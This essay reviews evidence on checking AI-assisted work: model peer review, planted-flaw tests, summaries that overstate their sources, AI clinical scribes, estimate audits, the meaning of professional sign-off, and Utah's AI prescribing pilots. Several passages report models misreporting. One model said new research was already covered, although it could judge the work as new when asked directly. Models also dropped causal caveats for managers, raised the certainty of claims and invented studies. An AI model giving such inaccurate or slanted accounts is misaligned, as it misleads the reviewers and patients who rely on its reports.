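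The rapidPeer reviews also had a different purpose from most peer review. The service asked reviewers to help authors improve their drafts, and not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal. King and Worthington did not measure whether the AI's suggestions led to better papers. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI can help authors improve drafts but argues that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor with human reviewers they trust. An author who receives twenty suggestions can ignore the five bad ones, but an editor deciding whether to publish has to know whether the one serious objection is right and whether the reviewer has missed another.

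### Finding planted flaws

In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models each review the same 200 articles, published in 2026 in leading journals including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6 percent of the 800 reviews. Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article. The worst model found 17 percent of the flaws and the best found 60.5 percent.

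One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5 percent of the articles. Another did so for all of them, so its verdicts can't help an editor tell stronger papers from weaker ones. The harsh verdicts are not necessarily wrong, because good journals also publish flawed papers.

These results are compatible with King and Worthington's because the two studies tested different things. King and Worthington asked whether a model's review was better than a human one across a wide range of topics. Hamroun asked whether a model's review mentioned one particular flaw, and did not compare the models with people. A model that found 60 percent of such flaws would miss 40 percent of them, but would still be a much better reviewer than humans who found 25 percent.

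Human reviewers may well be bad at finding errors. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. Gomenyuk (2026), in the Russian science magazine N + 1, describes a study led by Ruslan Rust that tested 15 models on reports of clinical trials with 14 types of methodological error. The models found between 53 and 99 percent of the errors, while 607 human reviewers in earlier research had found about 27 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score. Two other Claude models marked the results, but they used a fixed answer key, which limits how far they could have favoured Opus.

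| Test | Material | Planted errors that models found |
|---|---|---|
| Alharbi | 55 machine-learning manuscripts | 12.1%, or 22.2% when told to verify |
| Hamroun | 200 articles from leading journals | 17% to 60.5% |
| Litvak | 10 psychology papers | 30% to 71% |
| Rust's team | Reports of clinical trials | 53% to 99% |

The tests used different errors, models and instructions, so the rows are not a ranking. The models that Alharbi tested were also much older than those in the last row. But the choice of model matters even within one test. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found.

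Using several models catches more errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. In the seven cases they all missed, Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also add up when an editor combines several reviews. An editor who has to investigate fifty false objections to find one real flaw may give up before finding it.

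### One labelled AI review per paper

An area chair who reads an unlabelled AI-assisted review can't use any of these results, because they don't know whether a model helped write it or which one. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) tried a more open approach at its 2026 conference, which received nearly 29,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). Each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review received one labelled AI review in addition to the human ones.

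The organisers used a multi-stage system instead of a single prompt, then surveyed the authors. Li reports that authors preferred the AI reviews to the human ones in more categories than the reverse. They said the AI reviews' main weaknesses were poor judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and excessive length. Even from a reviewer with those faults, an objection about a missing control experiment could be useful to an area chair, but an overall score should count for less. The area chair can make that distinction if the review is labelled as AI-written.

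Labelling AI reviews also spares authors some work. AAAI did not require them to answer the AI review point by point. In ordinary reviewing they have to answer every comment, even if a model wrote it, and Li describes a paper that received more than 30 AI-generated points. In the ICML survey, 54 percent of respondents supported trying labelled AI reviews in some form, and 30 percent opposed them.

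Labeling the official AI review does not show whether the human reviewers also used a model. If one of them privately asks a similar model for the paper's weaknesses, the area chair will read much the same opinion in both reviews, with one presented as an expert's own. The human review will then appear to confirm the AI review, making both seem more credible. A conference could reduce this risk by hiding the AI review until the human reviewers have submitted theirs, but reviewers could still consult a model themselves.

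## What about estimates and summaries, where there is no fake citation to find?

People discovered most of the errors described so far by looking up references and finding that they did not exist or did not support the claims. Readers have no such simple check for a wrong estimate, a slanted summary or an unsuitable statistical method. The known cases therefore overrepresent fabricated citations among the errors in AI-assisted work.

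### What the known cases leave out

Suppose 100 reports contain a fabricated citation and another 100 contain a wrong estimate. If readers expose half the fabrications but only 2 percent of the wrong estimates, the public will hear of 50 fabrications and 2 wrong estimates. Fabrication will look like the main problem, even though the two errors are equally common.

The total number of wrong estimates is the number of known cases divided by the share that readers expose. Two known cases would mean 10 in total if readers expose 20 percent of wrong estimates, and 1,000 if they expose 0.2 percent. Unless someone measures that share, the known cases are consistent with either total.

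A lack of known cases is therefore little evidence of how common wrong estimates are. Experts may check the main number in a report more carefully than the footnotes. Events also expose some bad estimates, such as when a project costs twice the forecast. But by then people can blame inflation or poor management, and few will ask whether a model produced the forecast.

Checking every claim in a set of documents, suspicious or not, avoids this bias. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes such a check on AI-drafted updates to treatment guidelines for a rare lymphoma. Reviewers found 62 errors in GPT's drafts and 36 in Gemini's. GPT invented 12 studies, so searching for the cited titles would have exposed about a fifth of its errors. In 15 places it took the wrong data from a study, which a reader would notice only by opening the study. Both models also overstated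 the evidence, often presenting modest effects as "practice-changing". Most of the errors were of kinds that seldom make the news, though this was one project on one disease and the proportions may differ elsewhere.

### A correct calculation on unsuitable data

Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, describes how a weak analysis can look like a strong one. The title alludes to "vibe coding", in which people tell a model what program they want and don't read the code. In vibe econometrics, they ask a model to estimate the effect of a policy or programme without checking that the data suit the method. Readers then trust the result because it has the format of expert work, with tables, margins of error and assured explanations. Ashton calls this *confidence laundering*, and it can happen even when the analyst is sincere.

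In one of Ashton's examples, 30 school districts adopt a reading programme in 2023. An analyst asks a model for an *interrupted time series*, which compares an outcome's level and trend before and after a change. With invented numbers, the output might include this table:

| Share of pupils rated proficient | Estimate | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly trend | +0.3 points | 0.2 | 0.13 |
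| Change from 2023 | +6.0 points | 1.5 | <0.001 |

The small p-value means that a jump this large would be very unlikely if nothing had changed in 2023. A school board would probably conclude that the programme works. But the state also introduced a new reading test in 2023, with a different scale and a different threshold for "proficient". In simplified form, the regression is

$$y_t = a + b\,t + (p + m)\,D_t + \text{error}$$

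Here $y_t$ is the share of proficient pupils in year $t$, $a$ is the starting level, $b$ is the yearly trend, and $D_t$ is 0 before 2023 and 1 afterwards. The programme's effect is $p$ and the new test's effect is $m$. Because both began in the same year, the regression can estimate only their sum, which is 6.0 points. The new test alone could have raised the share by 6 points, or the programme could have raised it by 10 while a harder test lowered it by 4. More years of data from these districts would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't separate the two effects.

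The arithmetic in the table is correct, so repeating it would find no error. A better check is to plot the scores of districts that took the new test but did not adopt the programme. If their scores also jumped by 6 points, the programme probably had little effect. Ashton recommends plotting the raw data before any analysis of this kind. The plot takes minutes to make, but someone still has to find out why the scores jumped.

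Ashton's examples are composites, and the paper doesn't measure how often such errors occur. Analysts misused regressions long before language models existed. Ashton argues that AI makes the error harder to see, and also more common because people no longer need the skill to write the analysis themselves.

Some evidence suggests that models leave out warnings when a manager would need them. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models six business scenarios in which a correlation did not establish a cause. In one, companies that had adopted AI had lower labour costs, but they may also have differed from other companies in size and industry. The models identified a specific problem of this kind in 92 to 100 percent of answers when asked for an academic examination of cause and effect, but in 7 to 18 percent when asked for advice to present at a management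 meeting.

The wording of the academic prompt was close to an instruction to look for causal problems, which exaggerates the contrast. The low figures for management advice are still a concern, because managers do ask for advice this way. After Okumura asked the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", 73 to 100 percent of their answers identified a specific problem. One of the tested models scored all the answers, but its scores matched Okumura's own blind scores on 90 percent of a sample of 50. A consultant who copies the first answer into a slide would miss objections that the same model could have supplied if asked.

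### Summaries that overstate their sources

A summary can misreport a source even when its numbers and names are correct. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a summary's claim as broader than the original if it dropped a limit on who or how many people it applied to, changed a past result into a present-tense generalisation, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

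One study found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the doses and the 26-week period, and added a safety claim that was not in the study's conclusion.

For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with those written by experts at NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises research for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a broad claim were nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts. If 30 percent of the experts' summaries had contained a broad claim, for example, about two thirds of the models' would have, not five times as many. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

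The models differed widely on abstracts. Claude's summaries were not significantly broader than the originals, while Llama 3.3 70B's were much broader. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them worse, though it seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test was also strict, counting even a change from "was associated" to "is associated", which may not mislead anyone. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified.

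Newer models still change how certain a claim sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports. Another model judged which version sounded more certain, and its judgements matched the average human rating better than a typical rater's did. Most of the five models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a model changed chronic lung disease from a possible explanation for an X-ray finding to a definite one.

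These changes can add up when text is rewritten repeatedly. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from X-ray reports, 20 percent sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40 percent did after five, with each round starting from the previous version. Larger models did not always share this tendency. When GPT-5.4 rewrote scientific findings as news, it changed the certainty of 46 percent but raised it in only 15 percent, so it understated findings more often than it overstated them. When instructed to preserve certainty, the models raised and lowered it about equally often, but they still changed it in about 40 percent of sentences.

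Overstatement may start with what a model reads and how it judges the text. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may overuse sweeping statements because they treat such statements as more credible than people do.

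In the most recent test, which directly concerns misreported sources, Zyskind (2026, *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*) asked GPT-6 Astra and five other systems whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions taken from newly accepted papers. When asked for a yes or no, Astra correctly judged 98 percent of the questions to be new. In its ordinary answers, it plainly said the question was new for only 8 percent, and usually implied that earlier work had already covered most of the question. A reviewer who relied on such an answer could undervalue an original paper.

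In 43 cases, the models described a cited paper as answering all or nearly all of a question, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. The error rate is high partly because of the choice of questions, since no earlier paper could have fully answered a new question.

When Zyskind had the models compare the papers with the questions in a separate step, they rejected 31 of their 34 wrong descriptions. In a larger test on questions adapted from published papers, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong descriptions (87 percent) and wrongly rejected 15 of 245 correct ones (6 percent). The check is not fully independent, because the same model made the original mistake. But it uses the paper's text, which makes it more useful than asking the model whether it is sure.

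### Clinical notes that doctors sign

Many doctors now use an *AI scribe*, software that records a visit and drafts the note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 doctors created 7,545 notes this way. The doctors rated 356 of their own drafts. They found that 18 percent lacked something they would have included, and 11.5 percent contained something nobody had said. In 5.3 percent, an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

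These error rates are for drafts that doctors were deliberately inspecting, not for signed notes. If 5.3 percent of all the drafts in the pilot had a potentially serious error, that would be about 400 drafts. About 40 of them would have reached the medical record uncorrected if doctors had caught 90 percent, and about 200 if they had caught half. The study did not check the signed notes, so either is possible.

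Data on editing can't settle this. Among 960 notes with such data, doctors changed a median of 9 percent of the words and left 15 percent of the notes unchanged. Light editing doesn't prove carelessness, since the doctors had recorded no concerns about 68 percent of the drafts they rated, and correcting a dangerous dose may take only one word. But the average share of words changed ranged from 2 percent for one doctor to 69 percent for another, and a colleague who reads the signed notes can't tell how much each doctor changed.

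In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 713 edits in 200 notes from another Californian hospital. Most concerned clinical facts, such as tests, symptoms and medication. Only 4.1 percent changed how certain a statement sounded, for example from "due to" to "likely due to". Either the AI scribes seldom overstated certainty, or the doctors seldom noticed when they did. The study counted only corrections, so it can't show which.

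Omissions are harder to spot because nothing on the page is wrong, but doctors do find some. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words to 248 AI drafts and deleted 2,274.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that approval rates for notes were highest when clinicians drafted them with AI. But an approved note isn't necessarily accurate, and doctors differ in how much they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British family doctors who use these tools, 41 percent said they corrected nearly all of the generated documentation, and 16 percent said they corrected a tenth or less.

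Careful review can use up the time that the tool saves. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared notes that 164 emergency clinicians wrote with and without an AI scribe. The scribe reduced typing, but the median active editing time per note was 19.2 minutes with it and 18.4 minutes without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why estimates are expensive to check

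A reader can check whether a cited book exists by searching a catalogue. Checking an estimate takes most of the work of making it, because the reader has to find the inputs, decide whether the method suits those inputs and judge assumptions that can't be looked up.

Auditors have long faced this problem, because company accounts are full of estimates, such as the value of a building or the share of customers who won't pay. Under international auditing standards, auditors have three main ways to test an estimate. They can look at what happened afterwards, examine how the managers made the estimate, or make their own. Looking at what happened afterwards often takes little work, but the outcome may come too late. Making a new estimate can take as much work as the original.

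Regulators have so far said more about how firms control these tools than about how often the tools are wrong. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, reported that the largest audit firms did not formally monitor how automated tools, including those using AI, affected the quality of their audits. The firms therefore lacked good evidence of whether the tools had made audits worse. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, whose members value property, has a compulsory standard on AI, in force since March 2026, that requires surveyors to record whether they judge an AI output to be reliable when it materially affects their work. Neither body has established what share of AI-assisted valuations are wrong.

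Recalculating an estimate can confirm its arithmetic without testing its assumptions. Suppose a model values an office building at $12 million. The building earns $600,000 a year in rent after costs, and the model divides that by 0.05, on the assumption that buyers want a yearly return of 5 percent. A reviewer who repeats the division will get the same answer, but if buyers want 6 percent, the building is worth only $10 million.

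Comparing the valuation with recent sales can also expose the problem. If the building has 2,500 square metres of space and similar buildings nearby recently sold for $4,000 per square metre, it should be worth about $10 million. The surveyor then has a reason to ask where the 5 percent came from. This works only if the sales figures come from an outside source, since the same model could supply both a wrong return and wrong prices to match.

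For large sets of inputs, an expert can redo a random sample by hand. Suppose the model extracted the rents for a whole portfolio from 400 leases. If a share *e* of the rents is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in a sample of *n* is about

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

If 5 percent are wrong, reading 20 leases gives about a 64 percent chance of finding an error, and reading 60 gives about 95 percent. One error is enough to show that the rest need attention. The surveyor should also read the largest leases, because a random sample could easily miss the one that affects the total most.

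None of these checks reliably exposes an analysis that someone chose for its result. In another of Ashton's examples, a health insurer tests whether a new approval rule reduced unnecessary scans. The first analysis finds a 3 percent reduction that could be due to chance. After three rounds of plausible adjustments, the analyst has a statistically significant reduction of 9 percent and reports only that. Anyone who repeats the final calculation will also get 9 percent. Ashton proposes that analysts write down their main analysis beforehand, along with the results that would make them distrust it. This takes little effort, but it works only if the analyst keeps to the plan, and a model can produce another version of the analysis in seconds.

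### Human work also goes unchecked

People made bad estimates and slanted summaries long before AI, and most of those went unchecked too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which human-written media coverage exaggerated about 30 percent of scientific findings. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* notes that omissions are particularly common in existing intensive care records. If a model makes fewer errors than the person it replaces, its unchecked draft may be better than that person's.

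People did better than models in several direct comparisons, including the one with expert summaries in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. In Belem and colleagues' data, human-written science news changed the certainty of 23.9 percent of findings, compared with 44 to 75 percent for the five models. This comparison is rough, because the journalists had other information and were not simply rewriting a sentence.

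The University of Washington (2026) reports that notes by AI scribes scored lower than human notes in a study, especially on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. According to NEJM Clinician, eleven AI scribes and three clinicians worked from recordings of five simulated visits, and the raters did not know which notes were AI-written. Some of the recordings had background noise or muffled speech. The clinicians were writing for a test, and might have done worse at the end of a busy day.

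Other results are more favourable to AI. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared summaries by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 with those by experts. It found no significant differences, but it used a single consensus document on knee rehabilitation and limited each summary to 300 words.

These comparisons cover summaries and notes. A fair comparison for valuations, forecasts and cost estimates would give people and models the same information, then measure how far each estimate was from the eventual sale price or final bill. It would also have to include model estimates that a professional has reviewed and signed, since clients increasingly pay for these.

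## When is it reasonable to rely on a signature, and what is it for?

A signature can be evidence that a claim is true, because a competent person would probably have refused to sign a false one. It can also identify someone who accepts responsibility if the claim turns out to be false. A signature can do either without the other, though readers often assume it does both.

### Evidence and responsibility

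Suppose a model drafts 1,000 property valuations, 100 of them badly wrong, and a surveyor signs them all without reading them. The signatures give a bank no evidence that a valuation is right, because the risk of a bad one is still 10 percent. But by signing, the surveyor accepts responsibility for the valuations. If the bank lends against one of these buildings, the borrower defaults, and the building sells for $2 million less than its valuation, the bank can sue the surveyor and could recover the $2 million, which the surveyor's insurer may have to pay.

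A signature's strength as evidence depends on how much more likely the professional is to sign sound work than wrong work. In the catch-rate model, a reviewer who signs all the sound documents and stops 80 percent of the wrong ones is five times as likely to sign a sound document as a wrong one. That signature would raise the bank's odds of a sound valuation from 9:1 to 45:1. The surveyor who signs everything is answerable for the valuation but leaves the odds at 9:1. An anonymous peer reviewer who repeats a paper's calculations provides good evidence without being answerable to the paper's readers.

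Whether a signature matters more as evidence that a claim is right or as a route to compensation depends on what the reader wants to do with the claim. A bank that is sure of full compensation hardly needs the valuation to be right. A scientist who builds on a published result needs it to be true, and a patient deciding whether to have an operation needs correct advice, since money can't undo the surgery. Compensation also helps only people who discover the error, can show that it harmed them and have a legal claim against the signer. Outside readers of a consultant's report usually have no such claim, so the signature is useful to them mainly as evidence.

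### Should an expert's word replace your own reasons?

Philosophers disagree about how to treat the word of someone who knows more than you. Linda Zagzebski defends *preemption*, which she adapted from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz argued that a legitimate authority's order replaces the reasons a person would otherwise have acted on, and Zagzebski applies this to belief. On her view, if a cardiologist tells you your heart murmur is harmless, you should believe it because the cardiologist said so and stop weighing what you read online.

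*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the main argument for this view, which appeals to track records. If an authority is right more often than you are, you will do best by adopting its opinion every time, because any compromise gives some weight to the less reliable source.

On the *total evidence* view, the authority's word is one reason among others, though often a very strong one. If a patient knows that the cardiologist was looking at someone else's test results, for example, the cardiologist's excellent record is irrelevant.

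Both sides can accept the same arithmetic. If you override the authority in a share $s$ of cases, your accuracy changes by

$$s\,(h-m)$$

compared with always deferring. Here $h$ is how often you are right in the cases you override, and $m$ is how often the authority is right in those same cases. The track-record argument compares averages over all cases. But an authority that is right 95 percent of the time overall may do much worse in cases where it lacks a fact that you have. The practical disagreement is therefore about whether people can pick out those cases.

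Lange thinks some AI systems may qualify as authorities because they are reliably better than their users in a particular field, but argues that three objections to preemption apply especially strongly to them. An authority may have overlooked something the user knows, and a system's impressive record encourages users to assume that it hasn't. People can also keep trusting a bad authority because everyone around them does, and Lange argues that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that can expose an unreliable human expert. Finally, someone who drops their own reasons and gets only a verdict no longer understands why they believe it.

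The last two objections apply more to a program that labels scans than to a chatbot, which will give reasons on request and may contradict itself when asked again. But those reasons don't fully answer Lange, because explanations have often made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

Lange's own proposal is to defer by default to a system that has proved reliable, but to withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

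- The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange argues that this keeps experts' skills in use and justifies human control on grounds of accuracy as well as ethics. It also means that a user who finds none of the four situations acts as a preemptionist would. Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard, though some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

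### When the reviewer is less accurate than the model

The hardest test for the total evidence view is a reviewer who is worse at the task than the model, as some human peer reviewers may already be, going by King and Worthington's results. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 95 percent right, the reviewer would get 80 percent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 230 questions, and the model will be right on 190 and the reviewer on 40.

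| What the reviewer does | Model's errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong answers signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrides half of the disagreements at random | 20 | 95 | 125 |
| Overrides every disagreement | 40 | 190 | 200 |

Approving everything gives the fewest errors, but the signature then adds no information beyond the model's own record. On Lange's account, the reviewer should also approve everything, because a reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time is not "comparably reliable" to the model.

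The reviewer's opinion is still informative. When the reviewer and the model agree, the answer is right 98.7 percent of the time, but when they disagree, the model is right only 83 percent of the time. A reader who knew which 230 answers the reviewer doubted could get another opinion on those and rely on the rest. A bare signature on all 1,000 doesn't show which answers were doubted. On the total evidence view, a reviewer who disagrees with the model should keep its answer but be less confident in it, and say so.

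A weaker reviewer can also improve the answers by using information the model wasn't given. Suppose that in 100 of the 1,000 cases a doctor has learned something from the patient that is missing from the file. The model gets 30 of these wrong, along with 20 of the other 900. If the doctor decides those 100 cases, gets 2 of them wrong and leaves the rest to the model, the total falls from 50 errors to 22. This is Lange's fourth situation and the best argument for keeping a less accurate expert involved. The improvement depends on the doctor overriding the model only in those cases.

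Both views are harder to apply when there are two authorities in the chain. A patient defers to a doctor because of the doctor's record of making their own diagnoses. If the doctor starts deferring to a model, the patient is deferring to the model too, without any reason to think it reliable. The diagnoses may improve, but the doctor's old record is no longer good evidence of their quality. It is reasonable to rely on a signature as evidence if you have grounds to trust whoever or whatever made the judgement, or to think the signer checked it in a way that would have exposed a mistake.

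### Rules that require a human

Lawmakers often require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

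Green argues that none of these approaches reliably works. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each one. Officials with real discretion tend to use it badly, because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. The policies that require meaningful oversight don't define it, and the explanations and training they rely on have not solved the problem in experiments.

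Green's second criticism is that such rules make matters worse by giving people a reason to accept systems they would otherwise question. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because if the score may not change any sentence, it can't improve sentencing, and if it does change sentences, the court's concerns about errors and bias apply.

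The evidence for this is stronger for predictions than for documents. A lawyer can look up a case in a minute, but nobody can yet check a prediction that a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. Green also acknowledges an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many errors by a tool that scores families' risk of neglect and abuse.

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, give evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before using the algorithm for important decisions. The equivalent for an audit firm or a hospital would be to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch before telling clients or patients that a qualified person reviews everything.

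### Who takes the blame?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator nearest an automated system similarly absorbs the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, which protects the system's reputation at the operator's expense.

Elish's main historical example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge for the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission identified systemic problems but wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. Yet other people had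 designed the control room, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filter whose blockage set off the accident.

Green describes the same pattern in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

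How far this applies to professional sign-off depends on how much control the signer had. The lawyer in *Mata* who signed a brief that cited invented cases could have looked them up, so it is hard to call the blame misplaced. A junior radiologist who has to approve 100 AI-drafted reports in a shift is much more like the operators at Three Mile Island, because someone else chose the software and set the pace. Courts don't always hold only the signer responsible. When GMAC's signing officer approved hundreds of affidavits a day, the Maine court made the lender pay the homeowner's costs.

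Part of the usual defence of holding signers liable is that professionals who may have to pay for a mistake will check more carefully, or refuse to sign when they haven't had time to check. No study seems to have tested this directly for AI-drafted work, and the related evidence is mixed. Accountability reduced automation errors among students but not among professional pilots, and court sanctions have not stopped lawyers from citing invented cases in their filings. Liability should work best when it falls on whoever can change the conditions signers work under. If a hospital's quota leaves radiologists too little time to check, a claim against the hospital gives it a reason to lower the quota, while fining a radiologist gives it little.

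The other part of the argument is that an injured person needs someone to hold to account, which is convincing even if liability changes nobody's behaviour. A signature shows a patient whom to approach first, and a licensed, insured professional is easier to identify and sue than a software company whose model contributed one sentence to a report. But the signature may not settle who pays. Gitau (2026) notes in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that it remains unsettled how clinicians, developers and hospitals should share responsibility when a clinician accepts a wrong recommendation without proper scrutiny.

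Gitau also describes cases where experts may not agree on whether the signer made an error. A diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, normally requires at least 10 percent of the cells in a bone marrow sample to be abnormal plasma cells. Experienced specialists classify borderline cells differently. If one counts 9 percent and another 11, a signature on either report is weak evidence about the patient's disease. The signature still identifies whose judgement the hospital should act on and who should explain it to the patient.

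### A proof that anyone can check

Everyone further along the chain has to take an approval on trust. Lumbroso contrasts an approval with a recorded reason, which a later reader can test without trusting the people who passed it on. Such testing is most complete in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a suitably written proof.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The theorem implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs, except on a small fraction of inputs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks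 whether each step follows from definitions and earlier results, accepted it. PSI published the proof and code, so others can run the check and get the same result whether a professor, a student or a model wrote the proof.

Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, believed the proof before he understood it. He writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he did so because the proof had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through the argument.

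An earlier attempt shows why the certificate matters. In 2019 the mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein released a 19-page proof of the same conjecture. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson says he worked through it from start to finish, taking some standard facts on faith, and calls it "great". Another mathematician, Paata Ivanishvili, then found what looked like a fatal flaw in one step, and Keller and Klein retracted the paper. Aaronson, an honest and well-qualified reader, had missed the problem. Lean would not have accepted a proof with an invalid step.

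A reader of a Lean proof still has to trust the checking program and make sure the formal statement matches the conjecture. If someone had defined a term wrongly, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of a different theorem. But reading the definitions takes much less work than reading the proof.

The certificate also doesn't cover what people say about the theorem. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist with 137,000 followers on X, wrote that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead", meaning the hope that quantum computers will far outperform ordinary ones. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of advantage, and that he and Ambainis had already conjectured that this kind didn't exist. The theorem doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors large numbers. A journalist who cited the proof as support for Domingos's claim would be misreporting a real and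 correct source.

Most reports and court filings lack the exact definitions and fixed rules that make this kind of check possible. The conjecture concerns the *influence* of a bit, which is the average squared change in a formula's value when someone flips that bit between 0 and 1. In one of PSI's examples,

$$f(x)=0.1+0.5x_4+0.2x_1x_2+0.1x_3$$

Flipping bit 4 always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping bit 1 changes the value by 0.2, but only when bit 2 is 1, so its influence is 0.02. Anyone who does the calculation will get these numbers. But two competent analysts could give very different values for the world's unspent loyalty points, because they have to decide which schemes to count and what a point is worth. Software can check parts of their reports, such as whether the totals add up or a quotation matches its source, but it can't derive the assumptions from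 rules that everyone accepts.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a different approach, in which doctors gradually stop approving individual decisions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot by Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards, every day. In the last stage, a doctor reviews a sample each week.

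The early stages can miss a low error rate. Even if 3 percent of the prescriptions were wrong, there would be about a one in 20 chance of finding no errors among 100 patients. The chance would be about the same with 600 patients and an error rate of 0.5 percent. These figures assume that the doctor recognises every mistake, but a doctor who tends to accept the AI's choice will report high agreement whether or not the choices are good. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases, which would be stronger evidence if they had chosen a treatment before seeing the AI's.

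Sampling measures how often the system goes wrong but misses most errors. Suppose the AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, 1 percent of them are wrong, and the doctor reviews 20. Each week's sample has an 18 percent chance of including a wrong prescription, and the doctor would take five weeks on average to find the first. By then, about ten patients would have received a wrong prescription. That may be tolerable for acne creams. Nolla's AI can't prescribe oral medicines or treat severe acne, and it chooses only from treatments approved in advance.

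An earlier Utah pilot has caused a dispute over what a doctor's approval is worth. In the pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. A doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and about 10 percent at random after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked officials to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards.

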